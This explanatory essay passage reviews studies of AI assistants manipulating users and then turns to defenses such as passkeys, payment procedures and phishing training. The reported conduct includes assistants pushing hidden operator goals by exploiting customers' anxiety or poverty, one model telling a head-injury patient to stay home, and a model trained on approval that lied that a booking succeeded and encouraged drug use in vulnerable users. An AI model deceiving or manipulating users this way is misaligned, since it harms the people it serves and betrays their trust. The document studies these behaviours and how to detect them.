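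These explanations can all be partly true, and their importance may depend on the subject. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) suggests that the type of decision and the contents of the profile may explain some of the mixed results. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) argues that it is more useful to ask which kind of personalization works best, and by how much, than whether it can work at all.

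The explanations predict different results, so an experiment could separate them by varying both the profile and the format. Researchers would first record how each participant responds to a series of persuasive messages on different topics. On a new topic, they would randomly give the AI no profile, basic demographic facts, the participant's own record of responses, or another participant's record. Half of the participants would read a single message and half would have a conversation, with about the same amount of information in each. The comparison message would be the generic one that did best in an earlier test.

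| Explanation | Gain from the participant's own record in a single message | Gain in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The same arguments work on most people | Little | Little |
| Existing profiles are poor | Clear, and larger than from demographic facts | Clear, and larger than from demographic facts |
| Conversation already adapts | Clear | Little |

The other participant's record would serve as a check. If it helped as much as the participant's own record, the benefit would come from having examples of how people respond, not from knowing the individual. A lack of gain would be harder to interpret, because the model might be bad at using the record. The researchers would also need to test whether the model could predict the participant's responses to messages it hadn't seen.

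The experiment would have to be very large. Assuming changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, each group would need about 6,300 people for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 1 percentage point. Detecting a gain of 0.43 points would take about 34,000 people per group. With 150 people per group, as in the debates with GPT-4, the gain would have to be about 6.5 points to have the same chance of being detected.

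## Assistants that steer users toward someone else's goal

In the eight-week field experiment, the chatbot with secret instructions rarely had a chance to argue about basic income, because its users wanted to talk about other things. A chatbot can pursue a hidden objective more easily when it concerns the decision the user is asking about. For example, if an airline has instructed its chat assistant to promote vouchers, a customer who asks whether to take a voucher or a refund has already raised the subject.

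A phishing email arrives uninvited, so it needs a believable sender and reason for writing. People choose to use an assistant, often one offered by a company they already deal with, and tell it what they need, what they can afford and what worries them.

The user also can't see the assistant's instructions. These are usually in a system prompt, which the operator (the company deploying the assistant) writes and the model receives before the user's first message. Someone who doubts an email can phone the supposed sender, but a user who doubts an assistant's advice has to work out independently which option is better, and that is often the task they wanted help with.

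### A hidden objective with and without psychological tactics

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people each make three hypothetical decisions with help from GPT-4o. Some participants chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had four options, one of which was clearly best for the person described. The others were harmful in some way, such as a cheap tracker whose subscription would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. Participants rated the options, discussed them with the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

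The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three assistants. The first was neutral and had instructions to help the user. The second had the hidden objective of promoting a particular harmful option. The third had the same objective plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology, such as guilt and false urgency.

| Assistant | Switched to a harmful option: financial | Switched to a harmful option: emotional | Switched to the best option: financial | Switched to the best option: emotional |
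|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 42.3% | 5.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 4.4% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the plain hidden objective.)

The hidden objective had a large effect, and the list of tactics added nothing measurable. Each group had only about 39 people, so the tactics could have helped or hurt by ten percentage points. They may also have made the assistant seem more suspicious. In the financial scenarios, 13% of participants who used the assistant with only the objective mentioned signs of an agenda without being asked about motives, compared with 29% of those whose assistant also had the tactics, though this difference could be due to chance. Most people in every group still called their assistant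 helpful. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* that, in the journal version of the study, the odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold.

The experiment didn't test whether an assistant can steer people without modeling them. All three assistants, including the neutral one, received the participant's scores on a ten-question personality test, and the two manipulative assistants also had instructions to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and weaknesses. Comparing these two shows that a manipulator doesn't need a manual of psychological techniques, but not how well it would have done without personal information, although the information it had was crude. The participants were also acting out requests that the researchers had written, so the needs in the conversation weren't their own.

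The University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment that is better evidence that a detailed model of the user is unnecessary. The 3,700 participants chose between two investment funds and earned more for better choices. Both funds tracked the same index, but each was cheaper on one of two fees, so participants had to do some calculation to see which cost less overall. The chatbot apparently had no profile of any participant.

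| Advice | Chose the better fund |
|---|---|
| None | about 64% |
| Chatbot that recommended the better fund | about 87% |
| Chatbot with instructions to recommend the worse fund | about 34% |

Telling participants that the chatbot belonged to a bank that could profit from their choice did not measurably reduce the chatbot's influence. Financial knowledge gave only partial protection. Participants who chose to invest larger amounts tended to know more about finance. In this group, over 87% picked the better fund without advice, but fewer than half did after misleading advice. These figures are less reliable than the overall result because participants chose how much to invest.

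The same wrong recommendation worked on a large share of participants, so knowing more about each of them could have increased its success only to a limited extent. The chatbot exploited the fact that, for all of them, taking its advice was easier than finding the right answer. Writing tools can have a similar effect without giving advice. *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, from Neuroscience News, reports that autocomplete suggestions with a preset slant shifted the opinions of people who wrote essays with them, in experiments with over 2,500 participants. The writers did not notice the influence, and warning them about it did not prevent the shift.

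### How often a model manipulates and how well it succeeds

If tactics add so little, counting them may be a poor way to judge how dangerous an assistant is. Akbulut and colleagues tested this with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine studies, one for each combination of country and topic.

| Subject | Question for the participant | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
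|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Whether to support a policy | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus |
| Finance | How to divide a sum between a safe and a risky fund | Consult a financial adviser | Invest an extra bonus |
| Health | Which of two supplements to prefer | Consult a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial |

The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants believed the commitments were real. About a third read one-sided information cards. The others talked with a model that had a hidden goal. For half of this group, the model was also instructed to use specific manipulative tactics, and for the other half, not to deceive.

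In the public policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when its instructions asked for such tactics, compared with 8.8% when they did not. Both versions did better than the cards, but they did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or led them to sign a petition.

The finance and health results were less uniform. Instructions to manipulate made the model better at strengthening beliefs that people already held about the funds, but no better at reversing beliefs or getting people to invest. In the health studies, the version with those instructions reversed more beliefs than the other version or the cards. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so the health and finance results show the effect of the instructions, not the effect of using more tactics.

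Success also varied by tactic. People changed their minds less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. Fear and guilt may put people off, but the model may also have used them when someone was already resisting. The researchers didn't assign tactics at random, so these correlations can't distinguish the two explanations. The findings are consistent with the results from PUPPET, where scores for manipulative language barely correlated with how far people's beliefs moved.

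The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. This may be partly because the health cards, which resembled customer reviews, were unusually persuasive themselves. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so neither a company testing its assistant nor an operator with a hidden objective can assume that findings from British voters hold for Indian patients.

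### Explanations that defend a wrong answer

An assistant can also mislead people by giving a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. Li and Yin did this by fitting explanations to a model of how people decide. Without using such a model, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people 40 questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong, and a language model had written a plausible explanation for each wrong one. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

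| Main reason for the rating | Average trust in right answers | Average trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| The participant's own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |

Participants cited the explanation as the basis for their rating in about 65% of cases, and in those cases they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. This comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because someone who spots a mistake is likely to credit their own knowledge and so not be counted in the first row. The researchers had also removed the least convincing explanations. Even so, prior knowledge clearly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and most ratings didn't rely on it.

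The most convincing explanations resembled expert writing and gave citations or statistics in a neutral tone. Flattery and sympathy generally worked less well. A reader watching for emotional pressure would therefore miss the most convincing explanations.

Trust ratings don't show what people would do, but a smaller trial of 111 medical students measured decisions. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading AI explanations made the students less accurate at diagnosis. Correct explanations didn't make them significantly more accurate than having no explanation.

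### Using a weakness the customer has mentioned

None of these experiments isolated what happens when a user reveals a weakness. Jiang and colleagues did so with simulated customers. They wrote 540 everyday decisions, each with two options, and put them to 15 language models in four steps:

1. They asked the model up to 20 times which option it recommended when it had no hidden goal, and kept the decision only if the answers were consistent.
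2. They made the *other* option the operator's goal.
3. They had a simulated customer mention one difficulty: anxiety, lack of money, lack of knowledge or having nobody to ask. A matched customer said the opposite, for example that money was no problem.
4. Two language models judged whether each reply pushed the operator's option and whether it used the customer's situation as a reason to take it.

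This produced 619,600 replies. In one case, a customer who was very short of money asked an airline whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. When given no goal, the model recommended the refund every time. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the smaller sum.

An assistant may also use the opposite statement, for instance by suggesting an upgrade to someone who says money is no problem. The researchers therefore measured targeting as a difference between two increases:

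targeting = (increase in exploitation for customers with the difficulty) − (increase for matched customers)

Suppose a hidden goal raises the share of replies that exploit the situation from 5% to 25% for customers short of money, and from 4% to 12% for customers with plenty (invented figures). Targeting is the difference between these two increases, 20 − 8 = 12 percentage points.

The nine open models pushed the operator's option in 54.1% of replies when they had a plainly stated goal, compared with 13.9% when they had none. Their targeting depended on what the customer had revealed.

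| Customer's difficulty | Targeting by open models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Lack of money | 10.4 |
| Anxiety | 6.7 |
| Nobody to ask | 0.0 |
| Lack of knowledge | −3.4 |

Of the 15 models, 14 followed the operator's goal, and 12 used the customer's anxiety or lack of money to support it. They usually told anxious customers that the operator's option would bring relief, and told customers short of money that the expense was really a saving or an investment. One Gemini model, given the goal of keeping a customer with a head injury away from the emergency room, used the customer's anxiety as a reason to sleep it off at home.

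The plain instructions named only the goal, and the models came up with the exploitation themselves from a single sentence about the customer. That is far less information than a detailed model of an individual would contain, and the result resembles a salesperson's stock response to a familiar worry.

Models don't always behave this way. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the operator's option in at most about 2% of replies, whatever its instructions. GPT-5.4-mini often pursued the operator's goal, but it exploited users who were short of money less than users who had plenty. In one reply, it advised a customer with little money not to buy the seat selection it had instructions to sell.

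The study measured what the models wrote, not whether anyone would have followed the advice. Each exchange was a single message and reply, in English. The labels seem sound, since they matched the judgment of two human annotators in 96% of the cases where the annotators agreed with each other.

### Detecting exploitation from the conversation

A regulator or a customer's browser has access to the conversation but not the system prompt. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors on replies from the open models and tested whether they could separate exploitation from ordinary sales talk. Half of the test replies were exploitative, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. The detectors reached 79% accuracy from the reply alone and 83% with the customer's message as well. General language models that received only a description of the task averaged 62% at best.

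Real conversations would contain far fewer exploitative replies, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. In a more natural mixture, 9.1% of replies were exploitative. One of the better detectors found 67% of them, and 65% of the replies it flagged were truly exploitative. For every 1,000 replies, that means:

- 91 exploitative replies, of which the detector finds about 61 and misses 30
- about 93 flagged replies, of which 32 are false alarms

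This may be good enough to select conversations for human review, but not to penalize a company automatically. The detectors also missed more exploitation of customers with a difficulty than of matched customers without one. One likely reason is that kind and exploitative replies both mention the customer's trouble, often in similar words.

An auditor who wants to hold a company responsible, for instance under a legal ban on manipulation, must also show that the company's instructions caused the push. Jiang and colleagues tested whether detectors could identify this cause by measuring how often they ranked a push caused by the operator above one that arose without a goal. Guessing would score 50%.

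| Training and test | Score for tracing a push to the operator |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested on openly stated goals, open models | 94.9% |
| Trained on open goals, tested on hidden goals, open models | 61.2% |
| Trained on open goals, tested on hidden goals, commercial models | 53.3% |
| Trained on a mixture that included hidden goals, tested on hidden goals, commercial models | 84.3% |

An "open" goal is one that the operator didn't tell the assistant to conceal, though the customer couldn't see the system prompt in either case. When the assistant was told to sound like a neutral adviser, two human annotators also had trouble, with 56% and 66% of their answers correct. The detectors still recognized exploitation in these replies about as well as before, so a company could hide its role more easily than the exploitation. The detectors did worse with a type of difficulty missing from their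 training, where the equivalent score fell from 84% to 73%.

### Targeting that nobody ordered

A model can also learn to single out vulnerable users without being told to. When developers train an assistant on users' reactions, such as thumbs up and thumbs down, it learns to give more replies like the ones users approved of. If some users approve of harmful advice, this training rewards the model for giving it to them.

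In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models, mainly one with 8 billion parameters, on approval from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the attempt, so the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

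In another setting, users talked to the assistant as they would to a therapist about temptations such as drug use. Only 2% approved when it encouraged the harmful behavior. After training, the assistant encouraged the behavior in those users and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

A simple calculation shows why such a small minority was enough. Suppose that harmful encouragement gains one point of approval from a vulnerable user and loses one point from any other user. Encouraging everyone would change average approval by:

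0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.96

Encouraging only the vulnerable users raises it by 0.02. The gain is small, but training can keep reinforcing this behavior as long as the model can tell the two groups apart. Personalization produces a gain only when the best reply differs between groups, as it does here. The descriptions of vulnerable users hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the assistant, but the results were similar without these hints.

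The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, because the tests seldom reproduced the situations that triggered its harmful replies. Adding safety examples to training did little to reduce the behavior. Removing conversations that an AI judge considered harmful helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and began talking users out of booking.

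Later studies point the same way, though they also used simulated users. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang et al., 2025) found that an assistant became more dishonest through its interactions when only 10% of the simulated users were biased. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes a similar unintended misalignment in models that compete for the approval of simulated audiences.

| Study | Source of the goal | Targeting of personal weaknesses | Users |
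|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | Instructions | Ordered, but its effect not measured separately | Real |
| University of Bayreuth | Instructions | None reported | Real |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Instructions | Not tested | Real |
| Jiang and colleagues | Instructions | Measured, and not ordered in the plainest version | Simulated |
| Williams and colleagues | Approval during training | Emerged in training | Simulated |

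The experiments with real people show that assistants can steer users' decisions when instructed to. The evidence that assistants target users' particular weaknesses comes from simulated users, both when the assistant was given its goal and when the goal emerged in training. None of these studies measured how much such targeting helps an assistant steer real people.

Some evidence from real people suggests that the incentive behind emergent targeting exists. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in which chatbots were 49% more likely than humans to affirm a person's existing view. Participants liked these chatbots, whose advice left them less willing to apologize and more convinced that they were right. A developer who trains on user approval would therefore reward flattery, but a chatbot that flatters everyone has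 not necessarily learned which users to mislead.

Other influence that nobody instructed the assistant to exert also appears not to be tailored to the individual user. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summaries put a positive slant on it. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants in which models argued harder instead of reconsidering when users objected. The models were responding to what the user had just written, but this requires no knowledge of who the user is.

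Emergent targeting would be harder to trace than targeting ordered by an operator, because an auditor who obtained the system prompt would find nothing wrong with it. The targeting measure from Jiang and colleagues would miss it, since it subtracts whatever the model already does without a goal. To detect it, an auditor would have to give the model no goal and compare its replies to users who differ only in how vulnerable they seem.

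## Removing predictable choices and exposed data

Websites can deal with predictable passwords by rejecting the most popular ones, letting software choose passwords, or replacing passwords altogether. These defenses work even if people's habits never improve.

### Blocklists and generated passwords

A blocklist is a list of common, expected or leaked passwords that a site refuses to accept. A site that follows NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* must have one, along with several other rules:

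- A password must have at least 15 characters if it is the only protection, or 8 if the site also asks for a second proof of identity.
- The site must not demand a mixture of character types or regular password changes, though it must force a change if there is evidence that someone else has the password.
- The site must let people use password managers, which store passwords and can generate random ones.
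- The site must disable a password after 100 failed attempts in a row, or fewer.

If Yahoo had banned its 1,000 most popular passwords, an attacker with 100 guesses per account would have opened at most about 0.6% of accounts, compared with between 2% and 7% without the ban. This estimate assumes that the affected users would have spread themselves over the remaining passwords in the same way as everyone else. It is based on the Yahoo figures, in which the top 10 passwords opened about 1.8% of accounts and the top 1,000 about 7%. The passwords ranked 11 to 1,000 therefore had an average share of about 0.005% each, and no lower-ranked password can have a larger share than that.

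The real benefit would be smaller, because some people would choose an obvious variation of the banned password. NIST requires sites to explain each rejection and offer advice, partly to discourage this.

A blocklist does less against targeted guessing. An attacker who has someone's old password may easily guess a slightly changed version, even if that version is too uncommon to be on any blocklist. With an old password and some personal facts, TarGuess could usually get into an ordinary user's account within 100 attempts, the maximum that NIST still permits.

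Random generation removes the patterns that both kinds of guessing rely on. A password of 15 characters drawn at random from the 94 printable symbols on a US keyboard has 15 × log₂ 94 ≈ 98 bits of entropy. Knowing other people's passwords or the owner's birthday doesn't help an attacker guess it, but the owner can still type it into a counterfeit login page.

### How a passkey works

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of linked numbers called keys. The private key signs messages and the public key checks the signatures, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the web standard behind passkeys, describes how a site and a user's device set one up:

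1. The site sends the browser its own name and a random value, known as a challenge.
2. The user approves the request, for example with a fingerprint or a PIN.
3. The user's device creates a pair of keys for that site, keeps the private key and sends the site the public one.

Signing in later takes four steps:

1. The site sends a new challenge.
2. The browser passes it to the device and identifies the site that it is really connected to.
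3. The device looks for a passkey that belongs to that site and asks the user to approve.
4. The device signs the challenge, and the site checks the signature with the public key.

A thief who copies the site's database gets only public keys, which can't sign anything. Someone who records a signature can't reuse it either, because the next challenge will be different.

The second and third steps of signing in protect against phishing. In *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild*, Bhardwaj and Sastry (2026) give the example of a user who visits g00gle.com instead of google.com. The address may fool the user, but the device has no passkey for g00gle.com, so it will not sign. A login code sent by text message lacks this protection. The user can type it into the false page, and the attacker can immediately enter it on the real one.

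NIST defines phishing resistance as protection that works "without relying on the vigilance" of the person signing in. It therefore counts passkeys as phishing-resistant, but not codes that people type in. In *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) built two attacks on passkeys and still concluded that the claim of phishing resistance largely holds.

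Many people still choose a PIN to unlock the device, and their choice may be as predictable as any other. But the PIN works only on that device, so a remote attacker gains nothing by guessing it.

### How widely people use passkeys

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set three levels of security and require services at the middle level to offer at least one phishing-resistant way to sign in. US federal agencies must require their staff, contractors and partners to use one. Many passkeys sync between a person's devices through encrypted cloud storage. NIST doesn't allow these at the highest level because syncing requires a private key that software can copy.

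Estimates of passkey adoption depend on what researchers count. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes passkeys, surveyed 11,000 adults in ten countries for *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026). In October 2025 it published records from nine large companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) reports figures from Dashlane, a password manager company.

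| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Adults who say they have a passkey on at least some accounts | 75% |
| Adults who say they use passkeys most of the time or whenever possible | 49% |
| Accounts with a passkey at the nine companies | 36% |
| Sign-ins with a passkey at the nine companies | 26% |
| Dashlane users' logins with a passkey at Google | 28% |
| Dashlane users' logins with a passkey at eBay | 8% |

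The survey figures are much higher than the recorded ones, partly because a person with one passkey may sign in to everything else with a password. Dashlane's customers have chosen to use a password manager, so they probably care more about security than most people.

Passkeys are still spreading. In September 2026 the UK began introducing them for the more than 23 million users of GOV.UK One Login, according to Jadhav's *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login* (2026). But Bhardwaj and Sastry found that major services mostly offer passkeys alongside passwords. An attacker can then ignore the passkey and go after the password. Few companies have set a date to make passkeys compulsory, though Muncaster reports that Yahoo Japan's owner has announced a spring 2027 deadline.

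### What passkeys leave exposed

Someone who loses their phone needs another way into their account, and an attacker can pretend to be that person. NIST recognizes four recovery methods: a code the user saved earlier, a code sent to the user's registered address or number, a code sent to a trusted contact, and a repeat of the original identity check. Sites may add others, such as speaking to staff.

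Most of these methods involve a person whom an attacker could deceive. The owner or the trusted contact might read out a code, and an employee might believe an attacker's story. Among organizations that told the FIDO Alliance they could restore an employee's access, 40% cited verification by a manager or colleague as one reason for their confidence. NIST requires sites to notify the account's owner of every recovery. The notice can reveal a fraud but may come too late to prevent it.

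Passkeys also can't stop a payment that the victim wants to make. In a romance-baiting scam, the real customer signs in on their usual phone and orders the transfer. The passkey correctly confirms the customer's identity, but it can't detect that someone has lied to them about the investment.

### Procedures that limit deception

A passkey protects a user even if they believe a fake site is real. The closest equivalent protection against influence is a fixed procedure that applies however convincing a request is. Unlike a passkey, it works only if the person follows it.

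A bank customer can decide in advance to hang up on anyone who says they are from the bank, then dial the number printed on her card. She doesn't need to judge whether the caller sounds genuine. This rule makes her behavior more predictable, but it also makes her harder to exploit because an attacker who knows she will follow it still can't answer calls to the bank's number.

The experiment with ViKing, the automated telephone caller, suggests why a procedure could help more than a warning. Participants who received the strongest warning still had to decide which callers to trust, and a third of them gave away the confidential item. Many of those who gave nothing away put the caller off instead of refusing. A rule to call back would give such people a polite way to end the conversation and a safe next step.

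Calling back can confirm who someone is, but it can't show whether they are honest. A romance scam victim who dials the usual number will reach the scammer, and a customer who calls an airline about its slanted chat assistant will learn that the assistant belongs to the airline. In such cases, the useful check is to ask someone who has nothing to gain from the decision.

**Two-person approval.** A company can require a second employee to approve large payments. In an invented example, a fraudulent request has a 10% chance of deceiving each employee. If they judge it independently, it deceives both 1% of the time. But if the second employee trusts the first and approves half of the fraudulent requests that reach them, 5% get through. How much the second approval helps therefore depends on whether the second employee checks the request or relies on the first employee's judgment.

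Approval can also become a reflex. NIST no longer accepts a login method in which users compare codes on two devices and press a button to approve. Attackers had sent people so many requests that some approved one just to stop the annoyance. Users must now transfer the code from one device to the other, which they can't do without looking at it. For payments, a company could likewise have a second employee look up the supplier's account number independently, instead of approving the number on the screen.

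A delay before a payment leaves time for new information to arrive. This should help most against scams that depend on urgency, such as a call about a relative in distress, because the relative may answer the phone an hour later. It should help less against a scammer who has spent weeks building trust, since the victim will probably still believe the story the next day. Notifying a relative or colleague during the delay would bring in someone the scammer hasn't deceived.

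A spending limit reduces the damage even if every other check fails. If an account allows transfers of $1,000 a day and the family discovers the fraud after three days, the loss is at most $3,000, however good the scammer's model of the victim was.

Attackers can ask for an exception to any of these procedures. They may claim that the office telephone is broken or that the second approver is on a flight. If staff can waive a procedure for a good enough reason, it again depends on their ability to judge whether a story is true, so exceptions need a fixed procedure too.

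### Removing public details

People can also limit what an attacker knows about them by removing their information from the web. In the German university experiment, personalization multiplied the click rate by about 1.8 among people with public information. If a recipient removed every public detail and the attacker had to use a generic email, the risk of a click would fall by a little over 40%. More than half of the risk would remain, because a generic email needs no personal facts.

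Few people can remove all their public information, and the effect of removing only some of it is hard to predict. In the same experiment, people with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as the others, for unclear reasons. If profile length caused this difference, someone who deleted half of their public information might become more likely to click. Adding personal information would still be a bad defense, since better models may use long profiles well.

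The survey of US workers is a better guide to which details matter. Mentioning a coworker and a shared project most increased people's willingness to open the link, so removing such facts is likely to help more than removing a job title. But these facts often appear on an employer's website or a colleague's page, where the person cannot delete them.

Removing public details also does not protect private records. Someone who breaks into a colleague's mailbox can read about current projects, and a company whose assistant has advised a customer for months has a record of the customer's reactions. Hiding someone's age or politics would do little to protect them from persuasive arguments, because knowing these facts makes an AI only slightly more persuasive.

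Institutions can make exposed facts less useful by no longer accepting them as proof of identity. Security questions asked for facts such as the name of a first pet or a school. NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers* explains that the agency withdrew this method partly because the answers are often "private but not secret". Once no site accepts a pet's name as proof of identity, the owner can mention it in public without putting an account at risk.

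### Rewriting text to reveal less

Deleting names doesn't stop a language model from inferring who wrote a text, as the Reddit comment about a "hook turn" showed. A writer could keep the complaint but describe the maneuver as a slow turn at a junction. AI can automate this editing. One model guesses the writer's location, job or age and identifies the clues it used, and another rewrites those passages. They repeat this until the guesses fail.

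Small clues matter because they combine. Suppose a model infers that an anonymous writer lives in a city of 5 million people. One resident in 200 has the writer's job, one in 15 is about the same age, and one in 500 shares an unusual hobby (all invented figures). If these traits are unrelated, the number of people who fit is:

5,000,000 ÷ (200 × 15 × 500) ≈ 3

An attacker could then compare three people's public profiles with the anonymous posts. Removing the hobby from the text would raise the number of possible matches to about 1,700, while removing the age would raise it only to 50. The rarest details are therefore the most important to change, but the text may be of little use without them, as when someone asks for advice about a rare illness.

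Rewriting also protects only against inferences that someone thought to test. A stronger model may later find clues that an earlier one missed, and the writer can't delete copies that other people have saved.

### When unpredictability helps

Being unpredictable helps only when an opponent gains by guessing correctly, so it would not protect someone from phishing. People are also bad at being random, as the physics experiment showed, so it is safer to let software make the random choices.

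In *Evaluating Models of Human Adversarial Behavior Against Defense Algorithms*, Gutierrez, Černý and colleagues tested whether people could learn to predict three kinds of defense. They recruited 304 online workers to play attackers in a game of 50 rounds. In each round, the defender turned some of the five computers into decoys, and the player either attacked one computer or passed. Players gained 10 to 20 points for attacking a real computer and lost 5 to 20 for attacking a decoy. They could see these amounts but not which computers were decoys.

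The fixed defense always protected the same two computers. The random defense chose among four combinations of decoys, using the same odds in every round. The adaptive defense used a learning algorithm that gave each computer a score:

score = average reward from protecting it so far + √(4 ln n ÷ m)

Here n is the round number and m is how many times the defense has protected that computer. The first part favors computers where decoys have caught the attacker, and the second favors those the defense has rarely protected. After trying every computer, the algorithm chose the combination with the highest total score within its budget.

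| Defense | Average points won by players | Expected points for the best possible player |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 612 | 750 |
| Random | 248 | 447 |
| Adaptive | 173 | Not reported |

Players quickly learned to avoid the fixed decoys. The adaptive defense was the hardest to beat, but its advantage over the random one appeared only after at least 20 rounds, so it provides little reassurance to someone who faces a scammer once.

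The adaptive defense's choices were deterministic, as Gutierrez and colleagues point out in another account of the experiment, *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior in an Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*. It succeeded because it responded to what had happened, and players couldn't work out how. Software might be better at working this out than online workers who played for about ten minutes.

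The experiment doesn't show that adapting is better than randomizing in general, because the random defense had a weak point. It protected the fourth computer in only 30% of rounds, so a player who always attacked that computer would win 15 points in 70% of rounds and lose 5 in the others, averaging about 9 points per round.

A better random defense is possible under the game's published rewards and costs. It would protect computers 1, 3 and 4 in 48% of rounds, 2 and 5 in 40%, 4 and 5 in 9%, and 2 and 4 in 3%. Attacking any computer would then earn at most 3 points per round on average. Even a player who knew these odds could expect no more than 150 points over the game, fewer than players won against the adaptive defense.

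Randomness of this kind could strengthen the procedures for payments. If a company requires a second approval only above $10,000, a fraudster who knows the rule will ask for $9,900. Suppose software also sends a random 10% of smaller payments for a second approval. A fraudster who makes ten such requests then has a 65% chance that at least one of them gets a second check:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Even a fraudster who knows the rule can't tell which payment requests the software will select. The employees don't have to behave unpredictably, because they follow the same procedure for every payment it selects.

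## Training, automatic detection and rules for developers

Passkeys and call-back rules can protect people who don't notice an attack. Many employers also train their staff to notice attacks by sending simulated phishing emails. Anyone who clicks the link sees a page about how to recognize the next one. Dawkins and Haney (2026), in *Beyond the Click*, call the value of this training hotly debated.

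### What training achieves

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the best tests of phishing training so far. UC San Diego Health randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups, and each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. Those who clicked saw only an error message if they were in the control group, and a training page if they were in one of the other four groups. The training page was either plain text or a question-and-answer exercise, and it covered either phishing in general or the warning signs in the email they had just clicked on.

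| Training after a click | Average click rate | Training sessions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | – |
| General advice, text | 12.2% | 32.6% |
| General advice, exercise | 11.9% | 15.6% |
| Advice about that email, text | 12.0% | 24.2% |
| Advice about that email, exercise | 12.1% | 23.5% |

(The averages give equal weight to each of the ten phishing emails in the study.)

Training lowered the click rate by 1.7 percentage points on average, from about 138 clicks per 1,000 employees to 121. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on an email about an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

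The effect was probably small partly because few people read the training. Over half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds. In a typical month about 10% of employees clicked, and people completed 24% of training sessions, so each email led only about 2.4% of staff to finish any training. Tailoring the advice to the email made no clear difference. People who completed an exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who received one but didn't finish it. The people who finished may already have been more careful, although those who finished a text page showed no such advantage. The compulsory annual security course didn't seem to help, since employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before.

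Other large studies are no more encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) compared two equally large groups, one of which was assigned to see a voluntary training page after clicking on a phishing email. In that group, 801 people clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 in the group without the page. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) gave employees of a financial technology firm a lecture, a lecture with exercises, or no training, and later sent each of them one simulated phishing email. Neither kind of training had a significant effect on clicking or reporting among the 12,511 participants. However, only 462 of them were untrained, too few to rule out an improvement as small as the one at UC San Diego Health.

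*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a university with 19,341 employees to see how clicking on one email affects whether the same person clicks on the next. People clicked 20% of the time after clicking on the previous email, compared with 9% after not clicking. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people, but the paper estimates that a click and the training page that followed it raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked was sent to a training page, so the study can't separate the page's effect from the click's. Pages that discussed emotions and mental shortcuts, or that urged people to report suspicious emails, seemed to largely remove the increase, while pages that marked the warning signs on a copy of the email seemed to make it slightly larger.

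### The best evidence in favor of training

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger improvement at 20 European companies with about 1,300 employees. Anyone who fell for a simulated email had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The share of emails that led to an unsafe action fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

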